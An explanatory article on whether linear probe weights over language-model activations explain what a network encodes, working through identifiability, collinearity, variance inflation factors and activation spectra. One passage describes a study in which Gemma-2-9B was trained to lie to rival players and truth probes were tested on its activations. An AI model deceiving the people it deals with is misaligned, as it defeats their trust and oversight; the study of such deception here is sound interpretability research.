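# Can the weights of a linear probe be read as an explanation of a neural network?

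## What is a linear probe, and what would its weights have to show to count as an explanation?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a neural network's input from the numbers inside the network. For example, a researcher runs a language model on a few thousand statements, some true and some false, records the internal numbers for each, and fits a linear regression or linear classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from them. If the probe also predicts well on new statements, the information can be extracted from those numbers. Many papers then call the fitted coefficients a "truth direction" and treat them as a description of how the network represents truth. Good predictions alone don't justify that interpretation, because a linear model can predict well with coefficients that mean very little, as also happens in ordinary regression.

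### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, the vector has 4,096 entries, so a probe on one layer has 4,096 weights.

In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, researchers usually probe the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of a token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer reads its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another. A linear probe is therefore a fairly natural tool, since the network's own components also read the stream linearly, apart from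 a normalisation step.

### How to fit one

Each activation h has a label y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe computes a score, w·h + b, by multiplying each entry of h by its weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant b. The weights form the weight vector w, and its direction is w scaled to length one.

Least squares finds the w and b that minimise the sum of squared differences between score and label. When the solution is unique, w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c contains the covariance of each entry with the label. The inverse matters for interpretation because it makes each weight depend on all the other entries. An entry unrelated to truth can get a large weight just because it helps cancel noise in an entry that is related to truth.

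Logistic regression converts the score z into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the many-class version on image classifiers. They compared their probes, which take a reading without disturbing the network, to thermometers. They also noted that the fitting problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A convex problem can still have more than one minimum.

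A cruder method skips the fitting and uses the mean-difference direction, which is the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) builds a "correctness" direction this way from fifty labelled examples and applies it with one dot product. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proved that with unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference, where Σ is now the covariance within the classes. The two directions therefore agree if the entries are uncorrelated and equally variable, but in general they differ. On LLaMA-2 models, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but their directions had quite different effects when Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations.

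A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a network's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. This replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives both probe weights and mean differences as sources for v. The same 4,096 numbers can therefore be used to measure activations and to change them, and it is easy to treat success in one use as evidence of success in the other.

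### Three readings of one weight vector

Suppose a truth probe on layer 15 does well on held-out statements. Someone could go on to assert any of these:

1. A recipe for prediction: "Weight the 4,096 numbers like this, add them up, and the total sorts true statements about cities from false ones."
2. A description of the encoding: "At layer 15 the network represents the truth of a statement as a position along this direction."
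3. A claim about use: "When the network answers TRUE or FALSE, its later layers compute the answer from the position along this direction."

Held-out accuracy can establish that a probe's weights work as a recipe for predicting a property from the network's activations, but not that they show how the network encodes the property or that the network uses it. Even if the encoding claim is right, the claim about use may be wrong, because a network may carry information that no later part of it uses.

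Researchers who treat a probe's weights as the network's encoding, rather than as a recipe for prediction, often do so by definition. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fit a logistic probe at each layer and define its weight vector as the truth direction there. They then show that this name can fit badly. Probes trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B. On negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means an exactly reversed ranking.

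The problem seems to be the word "not". At layer 7, a direction whose relation to truth flips under negation explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, while a direction that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated sentences explained about 0.1. By the middle layers, the second direction explained more than the first. The early-layer probe therefore worked very well on affirmative sentences, even though it was a wrong description of how the network encodes truth.

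### What high accuracy leaves open

An old worry is that a high score reflects the probe more than the network. Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network before any training, when its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, even though the network had learned nothing.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking a probe with a control task. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no grammatical content, so a probe can only do well by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

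| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was a tenth of a point more accurate but had much more capacity to memorise. Selectivity also ranked the layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, and that the probes there rely on it.

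Control tasks have their own problems. Belinkov (2021), in the critical survey *Probing Classifiers*, points out that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of sentences, such as truth. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that nothing in the representation helps predict random labels. That criticism looks right, because each random tag is determined by the word's identity, which the activation encodes.

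Researchers still use such controls, now designed to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text outperform this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

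Even a perfect control only establishes that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap between decodability and use to the procedure. The researcher trains the network, freezes it, and then trains the probe on a different task, so the network's original task plays no part in training the probe. He cites an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy, in which they trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the activations. Testing whether the network uses a property requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

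Selectivity is also limited here because it is based only on a probe's scores. Two probes can have the same accuracy and selectivity but very different weights.

### Three tests for the stronger readings

For a weight vector to support the encoding claim or the claim about use, it has to pass three tests.

To count as an explanation, the weights must be identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the stated kind would determine them uniquely. If two entries of the activation always had the same value, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would give identical predictions on every input, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. The problem is milder when the entries are only nearly identical, because the data then support one answer, but the estimates still vary widely.

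The weights must be stable, changing little when the researcher refits the probe on a new or resampled dataset. Stable weights may still not be identifiable. When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, a fitting rule that always breaks the tie in the same way will return the same weights each time, even though the data don't favor them over the others.

An explanation must also match the network's computation. If it claims that a direction encodes a property, the property itself must be what varies along that direction, across all the inputs the claim covers. If it claims that the network uses the direction, later layers must depend on that direction to produce the output.

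*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can have definite weights without having a definite meaning. In a simple game, a model sees a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on those trials have identical weights. On rival trials, the two labels are opposite, so the two interpretations of the probe predict opposite outputs.

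With a Gemma-2-9B model that training had taught to lie to rivals every time, the probe fitted on allies got an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. It would be natural to conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. But a probe fitted on both kinds of trial got 1.000 on the same activations. (The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the bit outright, so it may be picking up a retained copy of the input.)

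In a second experiment in the same paper, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a range of system prompts and compared a probe refitted for each prompt with a single probe carried over from a reference prompt. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, so the usual accuracy check would not have distinguished them. On the same rival trials, however, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

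*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a match should be the normal case. Parts of a transformer, including the final output matrix, read the residual stream linearly, and the paper proves that any feature decoded through such a linear interface must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. Saurez, Lee and Har also trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. It reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on its activations reached about 20%. The linear probe worked in runs where the network happened to find a circular encoding of the numbers.

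This is decent evidence that linear readouts push networks towards linear encodings, but it is weaker evidence about any particular probe. The theorem concerns features that the network itself decodes linearly, whereas a successful probe shows that an outside regression can decode whatever the researcher chose to label. Even with a proof that the right subspace exists, the fitted w may lie outside it.

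### Single coefficients and whole directions

People read probe weights in two ways. Some look at individual coefficients to see which inputs matter most. For example, Barez and colleagues mention 2019 work by Dalvi and colleagues that used probe weights to pick out the neurons responsible for a concept. Others treat the whole weight vector as one object.

The first way needs coordinates that each mean something on their own. Neurons partly meet this requirement because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are a better candidate. An SAE is a model that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle-layer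 residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of these features are specific enough to name. Instead of using the network's own units, a researcher can also fit a probe to scores for named concepts, such as how formal a text is or whether it mentions a city.

The individual weights of a probe on raw residual-stream coordinates depend on the choice of axes. If we apply any rotation R to the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, the network still computes the same function. The activation h becomes Rh and the probe's weights w become Rw. The score is unchanged because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, but the weight on entry 137 can now take almost any value. The rotation preserves the angles between w and other directions in the stream, as well as the ranking of inputs by score, so anyone interpreting whole directions should look at these.

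In practice, some axes do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took on extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found no such axes after training with plain gradient descent. Models that the 2023 team trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the special axes look like a by-product of training. They are mostly a nuisance when reading a probe's weights, because multiplying a coordinate by 20 and dividing its weight by 20 leaves the probe's output unchanged.

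Using named features solves the problem of arbitrary axes, but the weights still have the usual difficulties of regression. Suppose a truth probe gives a weight of 2 to "mentions a capital city" and −1 to "mentions a country". The −1 means that the score falls by 1 when the country feature rises by one unit and the capital feature stays fixed. If the two features nearly always rise together in the training statements, the −1 is estimated from the few statements where one rises without the other.

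## When do the data fix the weights?

Regression theory shows how to estimate the uncertainty in a weight, such as the −1 on "mentions a country". It also covers a worse case, in which the training examples give no way to separate the features' effects. Many different weight vectors then fit the data equally well, and which one is reported depends on the fitting algorithm.

### More dimensions than examples

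Suppose a researcher fits a probe to 64 labelled statements, using activations with 2,048 entries. Each statement gives one equation, w·h + b = y, and there are 2,049 unknowns. Infinitely many solutions will normally match all 64 labels exactly.

These solutions can differ along directions in which the 64 training activations don't vary. Subtracting the average activation from each one leaves vectors that span at most 63 dimensions, so there are at least 1,985 independent directions of this kind. If u is any combination of them, u·h is the same for all 64 examples. Adding u to w therefore shifts every training score equally, and a change in b can cancel the shift, leaving every training prediction the same. A new statement may well differ from the training examples along u, and the original and modified probes can then disagree about it by any amount.

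The covariance matrix Σ has no inverse here, so the formula w = Σ⁻¹c doesn't apply. Least-squares routines instead usually return the weight vector with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit. Gradient descent on centred activations reaches the same vector if it starts from zero, because each step adds a combination of the training activations, and no such combination has a component in the 1,985 unseen directions. If it starts from random weights, their components in those directions never change. A weight of zero along an unseen direction therefore results from the fitting method and isn't evidence that the network encodes nothing there.

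Logistic regression fails in another way. With 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, some weight vector will normally give every true statement a positive score and every false one a negative score, even if the labels are random. Once a vector separates the classes perfectly, making it longer always improves the fit. For example, a score of 2 on a true statement means a predicted probability of 0.88, and doubling all the weights raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98. No finite weight vector fits best, so the optimiser runs until it meets its stopping rule, and the length of w mostly reflects that rule.

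The direction of w does converge under gradient descent, to the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, but slowly enough that the number of steps can still matter. That direction depends only on the few examples closest to the boundary. The popular package scikit-learn penalises squared weights by default, which stops the weights from growing without limit and makes the solution unique, though dependent on the strength of the penalty.

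When dimensions outnumber examples, a perfect fit to the training examples is thus no evidence for anything. Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, but wide layers make high accuracy easy to achieve there too. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use classical results on random features to argue that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input near-perfectly from a rich enough random network. They also simulated this by feeding two hidden numbers through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

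### Two nearly identical features

With more examples than dimensions, there is usually a single best fit, but its weights can still be far from the true ones. Suppose a researcher has 100 examples with two features, x₁ and x₂, which could be "mentions a capital city" and "mentions a country". Each feature is standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The target is y = x₁ + noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1, so the true weights are (1, 0).

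Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the two features with the target. The least-squares weights are

w₁ = (c₁ − 0.99c₂) / 0.0199 and w₂ = (c₂ − 0.99c₁) / 0.0199,

where 0.0199 is 1 − 0.99². With unlimited data, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.99, which gives exactly (1, 0). The weights are therefore identifiable.

If noise in the sample makes c₂ come out as 1.00 instead of 0.99, the weights become (0.50, 0.50). If c₂ comes out as 1.02, they become (−0.49, 1.51), and x₂ looks like the important feature. Errors of this kind are common with 100 examples, because the difference between c₁ and c₂ then has a standard error of 0.014. The first error is less than one standard error, and the second is about two.

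The general formula takes a few lines. Put the standardised features in a table X with one row per example, and let C be their correlation matrix, so that XᵀX = nC. If y = Xw* + ε, where w* holds the true weights and ε the noise, then the least-squares estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The estimation error is the last term. If the noise is independent across examples and has variance σ², the covariance of the estimated weights is

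Cov(ŵ) = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ = (σ²/n) C⁻¹.

In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression without assuming that the true relation is linear. They also show that the expression is a lower bound on the total variance, because drawing new features along with new noise can only increase the variance.

In the example, the diagonal entries of C⁻¹ are 50.25 and the off-diagonal entries are −49.75. Each estimated weight has variance 50.25/100, so its standard error is 0.71. Over repeated samples, the estimate of w₁ would mostly fall between −0.4 and 2.4, although its true value is 1.

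### The variance inflation factor

The diagonal of C⁻¹ has a simple meaning. Regress one feature on all the others and keep the residual, which is the part of the feature that the others cannot predict. The weight on that feature in the full regression equals the slope from regressing y on this residual alone. The variance of a single slope is the noise variance divided by n times the variance of the predictor. For a standardised feature the residual has variance 1 − R², where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the others predict. So

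Var(ŵⱼ) = (σ²/n) × 1/(1 − Rⱼ²).

The second factor is the variance inflation factor (VIF). In the example, R² is 0.99² = 0.9801, so the VIF is about 50. The 100 examples therefore determine w₁ about as well as two examples would if the features were uncorrelated.

The VIF detects dependencies that a table of pairwise correlations does not show. Suppose a feature is the sum of 50 uncorrelated features with equal variance. Its correlation with each of them is only 0.14, but together they predict it exactly, so its VIF is infinite. In the probe's sample of 64 examples, any one entry can normally be predicted perfectly from the other 2,047, so every VIF is infinite there too.

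### Condition indices and variance shares

A researcher can't tell from a VIF how many near-dependencies there are, or which features are involved in the same one. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch proposed a fuller diagnosis in their 1980 book *Regression Diagnostics*. *Collinearity Diagnostics in gretl* (Adkins, Waters and Hill, 2015) explains it step by step.

The researcher scales each column of X to length one and computes the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue measures how much the scaled features vary along one direction, so a tiny eigenvalue means some combination of features is almost constant. The condition index of a direction is the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to that direction's eigenvalue. Based on simulations, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch classed dependencies as weak when the index is below 10, moderately strong from 10 to 30, strong from 30 to 100, and very strong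 above 100.

The next step is to split the variance of each weight among the directions. The variance of weight j is the noise variance times the sum of vⱼₖ²/λₖ over all directions k, where λₖ is the eigenvalue for direction k and vⱼₖ is the entry for feature j in that direction's unit vector. Dividing each term by the sum gives the variance-decomposition proportions. By their rule, collinearity is harmful when one direction with a high condition index accounts for at least half the variance of each of two or more weights.

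In correlation units, the running example has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. The first belongs to the direction in which both features rise together, and the second to the direction in which one rises while the other falls. The variance of each weight is proportional to 0.5/1.99 + 0.5/0.01, or about 0.25 + 50, so the second direction accounts for 99.5% of it. The VIF of 50 is five times the usual cut-off of 10, but the condition index is only 14, below the common threshold of 30 at which Adkins and colleagues say an index should immediately attract attention.

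The variance shares are the more useful part because they also identify the weights that the collinearity doesn't affect. If the regression had a third feature, uncorrelated with the other two, the tiny eigenvalue would contribute nothing to the variance of that feature's weight, which would have a standard error of 0.10. A researcher who only cared about that weight could ignore the collinearity.

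When several eigenvalues are tiny, the method identifies the features involved but cannot separate the different relations among them. This makes it less useful for raw activations. Activations with 4,096 entries may have hundreds of low-variance directions, each mixing thousands of entries, so the method would probably identify almost every probe weight as affected.

### Sums, differences and predictions

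When the estimate of w₁ is too high, the estimate of w₂ is nearly always too low by about the same amount. The variance of the estimate of any combination a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ is (σ²/n) aᵀC⁻¹a, which gives a standard error of 0.10 for the sum w₁ + w₂ and 1.41 for the difference w₁ − w₂. A hundred examples are therefore enough to show that the two weights add up to about 1, but they give almost no information about how that total is split between them.

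Statisticians call a combination of weights estimable if every best-fitting weight vector gives it the same value. If x₁ and x₂ were identical, the sum of their weights would be estimable but the individual weights would not. With a correlation of 0.99, every combination is technically estimable, but the standard error of the difference between the weights is about 14 times that of their sum. A researcher could reasonably report that "mentions a capital city or its country" has a weight of about 1, but not which of the two matters.

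The score of a new example is x₁ŵ₁ + x₂ŵ₂. Because x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in almost every example, the score depends mostly on the sum of the weights, which is well determined. Averaged over new examples from the same distribution, errors in the weights add about σ²d/n to the prediction variance, where d is the number of features. Here that is 0.02, compared with a noise variance of 1. The correlation doesn't appear in this expression because new examples hardly vary along the directions in which the weights are badly estimated. So a probe can predict almost as well as possible while its individual weights are close to arbitrary, and a held-out test will not reveal that they are.

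That protection disappears when the correlation changes. Smith, in *The Trouble with Multicollinearity Measures*, a working paper from 1987, works out the forecasting error for two features when their correlation is r in the old data and s in the new data. For standardised features, the extra variance per prediction is

(σ²/n) × 2(1 − rs)/(1 − r²).

With r = s = 0.99, this gives the 0.02 above. If the new features are uncorrelated, it rises fiftyfold to 1.0, which is as large as the noise. If the correlation reverses to −0.99, it doubles to 2.0.

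The truth probes that ranked negated statements backwards may be an example of this. On affirmative sentences, a signal for truth and a signal that flips under negation have the same sign, so the training data could not determine which one the probe should weight. Adding examples that break the correlation resolves this ambiguity much faster than adding more affirmative sentences.

### The VIF depends on the coordinates

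So far the features have been named things, such as mentions of cities. The entries of an activation, however, are coordinates along largely arbitrary axes, and rotating those axes changes the VIFs.

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a dataset's coordinates are uncorrelated, ordered by variance. In the running example they are (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1.99, and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with variance 0.01. A regression on these two coordinates makes the same predictions as a regression on x₁ and x₂. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so each has a VIF of 1.

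| Weight on | True value | Standard error (n = 100) | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.71 | 50 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.71 | 50 |
| First principal component | 0.71 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Second principal component | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1 |

The weight on the second component has the largest standard error of the four, although its VIF shows no collinearity. The rotation has replaced a high correlation with a low variance. Smith makes this point with the formula for a weight's variance when features are not standardised, σ²/(n s²(1 − R²)), where s² is the feature's variance. A change of coordinates can increase 1 − R² and reduce s² without changing their product.

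Smith applies this to a well-known dataset on acetylene production. In the original units, the feature x₁² had a VIF of 2.5 million. In an earlier analysis, Marquardt and Snee had centred and scaled the variables, which reduced the VIF of the corresponding term to about 1,800. The variance of that term fell by the same factor, so the estimate of its weight was exactly as uncertain as before. Smith concludes that centring and scaling hid the multicollinearity without removing it.

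Smith objects to condition indices on similar grounds, since they change with the units and with how the researcher arranges the variables. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch had recommended choosing coordinates that match the parameters of interest. Smith replies that researchers rarely have a full set of such parameters, and that the column rescaling used by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch changes the parameters. He proposes specifying the examples on which someone will use the model and measuring the prediction error on those examples.

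For a probe, his objection has less force against the plain eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix, without any rescaling of columns. A rotation leaves these eigenvalues unchanged, and rotation is the main freedom in the choice of axes. They still don't settle whether a given weight is trustworthy. In principal-component coordinates, the ratio of a true weight to its standard error is

|wₖ|√λₖ / (σ/√n).

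The numerator is how much component k makes the target vary. A low-variance direction can therefore have a well-determined weight if the property depends on it strongly enough. In the running example, the numerator is 0.07 and the denominator is 0.10, so 100 examples are too few.

### How unevenly activations vary

Language model activations have very uneven spectra, at least in the middle of the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much of the variance lies along the first principal component in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 65,705 activations. The share is 5% in the token embeddings, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and about 93% from layer 3 to layer 6. It then declines unevenly to 64% at the last layer and drops to 6% after the final normalisation step. In three randomly initialised copies of the model, the share stays between roughly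 4% and 5% at every stage, so training causes the concentration.

Variance is also concentrated in a few directions in other models, but at different layers. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) uses the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals 1 when a single direction has all the variance and the number of dimensions when all share it equally. The ratio is 1.09 in the middle layer of a Qwen model, 1.04 in Qwen3 and 1.02 in Qwen2.5-7B. At the final layer, variance is spread much more widely in the Qwen models but concentrated in a few directions in the GPT-2 family.

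These figures depend on how the researcher prepares the activations. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scales every activation to length one and pools all the layers. In six models with roughly 5,000 dimensions each, 30 principal components then account for 40% to 90% of the variance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) analyzes only what each layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream, and finds that these additions are concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

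The feed-forward parts of the network have a smoother spectrum. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits their eigenvalues with a power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α), and reports α of about 1.1 to 1.3 for LLaMA. If α is 1.2, the first eigenvalue is about 22,000 times the 4,096th, and the standard error of a probe's weight would be nearly 150 times larger on the 4,096th component than on the first.

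A published condition number can depend on a constant added to the eigenvalues. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates a covariance matrix from 600 activations per layer, adds 0.001 to each eigenvalue, and reports that the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, stays below 400,000. But 600 activations vary along at most 599 directions, so in a model with thousands of dimensions, all the remaining eigenvalues are zero before the addition and 0.001 after it. Without the added constant, the ratio would be infinite. With it, the reported bound shows only that the largest eigenvalue was below about 400.

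*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows the effect on an actual probe, fitted by least squares to predict people's birth years from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. The fit used 8,000 prompts for 4,096 dimensions, so the best fit was unique. The variance of the activations was 25,570 along their top principal component and 0.021 along the direction of the fitted probe, more than a million times smaller.

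Their explanation relies on least squares fitting each direction separately in principal-component coordinates. The weight on a direction is its covariance with the target, birth year, divided by its variance. If a direction with standard deviation σᵥ is unrelated to birth year, its sample covariance will still typically be about σᵥσ_f/√n in size, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σᵥ² gives a spurious weight of about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows as the direction's variance shrinks. With 8,000 prompts and a standardised target, a direction with a variance of 0.021 would get a weight of about 0.08 from noise alone, while the top component would get about 0.00007.

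Most of the directions look like noise by this standard. Emneby and colleagues found the components on one half of the prompts and measured their covariance with birth year on the other half. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. Some of these may carry a weak signal, but the sample is too small to tell.

In this case a held-out test did show that something was wrong. With an 80/20 split, the probe's mean squared error was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out prompts. Textbook theory explains this gap well. For roughly normal features and independent noise with variance σ², the expected training error is σ²(1 − d/n) and the expected held-out error is about σ²/(1 − d/n). With n = 6,400 training prompts and d = 4,096 dimensions, the held-out error should be 7.7 times the training error, and the measured ratio is 7.6. But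 neither formula depends on the correlations between features, so the test shows that the probe had too few examples per dimension but not which parts of the weight vector to distrust.

Dropping the low-variance directions and fitting the probe on the rest is safe only if the network keeps the information that matters in the high-variance directions. Kutluozen and colleagues found this in their simulation, where they trained a network to recover the two hidden numbers under strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The top two components ended up with 99.57% of the variance and encoded the two numbers almost linearly. Language models seem to rely on low-variance directions too. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* estimates that in all six models it tested, the computation after the final layer needs 70% to 90% of the available dimensions, no matter how few of them have most of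 the variance.

### Is collinearity only a shortage of data?

Econometricians have argued for decades about whether multicollinearity deserves special treatment. Arthur Goldberger, the best-known sceptic, parodied the usual treatment of it in his 1991 textbook, in a passage that Giles (2011) reproduces on his econometrics blog. Goldberger notes that textbooks spend many pages on multicollinearity and very few on small samples, and suggests that this is because small samples lack "an exotic polysyllabic name". He names the problem "micronumerosity" and writes the missing chapter, which distinguishes exact micronumerosity, where n = 0, from near micronumerosity, which makes estimates imprecise.

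The formula for the variance of a weight, σ²/(n(1 − R²)), supports the joke. Because n and 1 − R² are multiplied, a large value of one can make up for a small value of the other. In the running example, about 5,000 examples would bring the standard error of each weight down to 0.10, the value that 100 examples would give if the features were uncorrelated. On this view, a separate diagnosis of collinearity adds nothing, because the standard error already includes all the harm that collinearity does.

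O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, uses the same algebra to argue against rejecting a regression because some VIF exceeds 4 or 10. He compares two regressions. The first has 100 cases and a VIF of 1.25, its predictors explain 40% of the variance in the outcome, and the weight of interest is 3 times its standard error. The second has a VIF of 40, but it also has 1,585 cases and its predictors explain 95% of the variance, so the weight is 7.35 times its standard error. The second regression is unacceptable by the usual cut-offs, although its estimate is much more precise.

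O'Brien also warns against lowering a high VIF by dropping a feature, because the remaining weights then measure something different. In the running example, dropping x₁ and keeping x₂ lowers the VIF from 50 to 1 and gives x₂ a weight of about 0.99, with a standard error of 0.10. Both diagnostics look excellent, but x₂ has no effect on the target, and its weight reflects the effect of x₁.

Recent work has extended the criticism to low VIFs. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that a score below some threshold is no valid reason to dismiss false positives caused by collinearity, though such diagnostics are often used to reassure reviewers. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2025) applies O'Brien's argument to regressions that leave out relevant variables or are otherwise misspecified. Probes on hand-picked features are especially likely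 to leave out relevant variables, since nobody knows all the features the network uses.

Goldberger and O'Brien are right about near-collinearity in a correctly specified regression with independent noise. A probe's weights should be judged by their standard errors, and a VIF cut-off is particularly pointless when the axes are arbitrary. Their argument doesn't cover exact dependencies that hold in every possible example, because adding examples can't remove them. Networks can have such dependencies built in. For instance, standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation's entries, so its outputs always sum to zero before any rescaling.

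Emneby and colleagues eliminated sampling error in a second experiment. They took a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process and fitted a least-squares probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighting each by its probability. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ still held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. They leave open why such low-variance directions covary with the target. The activations came from the network's final layer normalisation, so this direction may be an exact linear dependency that rounding errors made very slightly inexact. If so, the fit is unique only because of the rounding.

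## Do more data or regularisation make the weights readable?

More data solves the problem in the running example because the true relation is linear and the regression includes every feature that matters. Neither condition is guaranteed for real measurements. Sharma and colleagues used two physics datasets to test how much adding data helps.

### Twenty times as much data

The first dataset covers 21,263 superconducting materials. The target is each material's critical temperature, below which it loses all electrical resistance. The 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten summary statistics (mean, geometric mean, range and so on) for each of eight properties of those elements. The second dataset covers 40,000 simulated particles in a glass-forming liquid. The target is how far a particle tends to move, and the 60 features are six measures of its surroundings, such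 as density, each averaged over ten distances.

Both sets of features contain many near-duplicates. In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of the atomic radius has a VIF of around 10,000 and one of the largest least-squares weights. The VIFs in the glass data are even higher.

Sharma and colleagues fitted least squares to 500 bootstrap samples, first with ten examples per feature (810 materials or 600 particles). The weights varied between samples by at least their average size. With 200 examples per feature, they varied much less, and the regressions generalised well. R² was 0.738 on the training data and 0.735 on the test data for superconductors, and 0.741 and 0.739 for the glass. With features and target both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the VIF formula implies that the standard error of the atomic-radius weight fell from about 1.8 to 0.4, so that weight is still rather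 uncertain even with 16,200 materials.

A second problem did not shrink. The mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs in the larger samples too. In the glass data, the weights swung up and down between features averaged over neighbouring distances. (The average weights hardly changed between the two sample sizes, but that is weak evidence, since all the bootstrap samples come from one dataset and their average stays close to the fit on all of it. The narrower spread is better evidence that the opposite signs aren't noise.)

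The arithmetic for two features shows how this can happen without any sampling error. If their correlation is r, and c₁ and c₂ are their correlations with the target, then

w₁ + w₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/(1 + r) and w₁ − w₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − r).

Suppose two features have a correlation of r = 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with the target. Their weights are then 1.30 and −0.70, and more data would not change them. The 0.02 gap between the correlations could come from a real effect, a curved relation or a missing feature. The difference between the weights is this gap divided by 1 − r, or 0.01, which makes the gap look very important. With many correlated features, the low-variance directions tend to alternate in sign from one feature to the next, so the weights do too.

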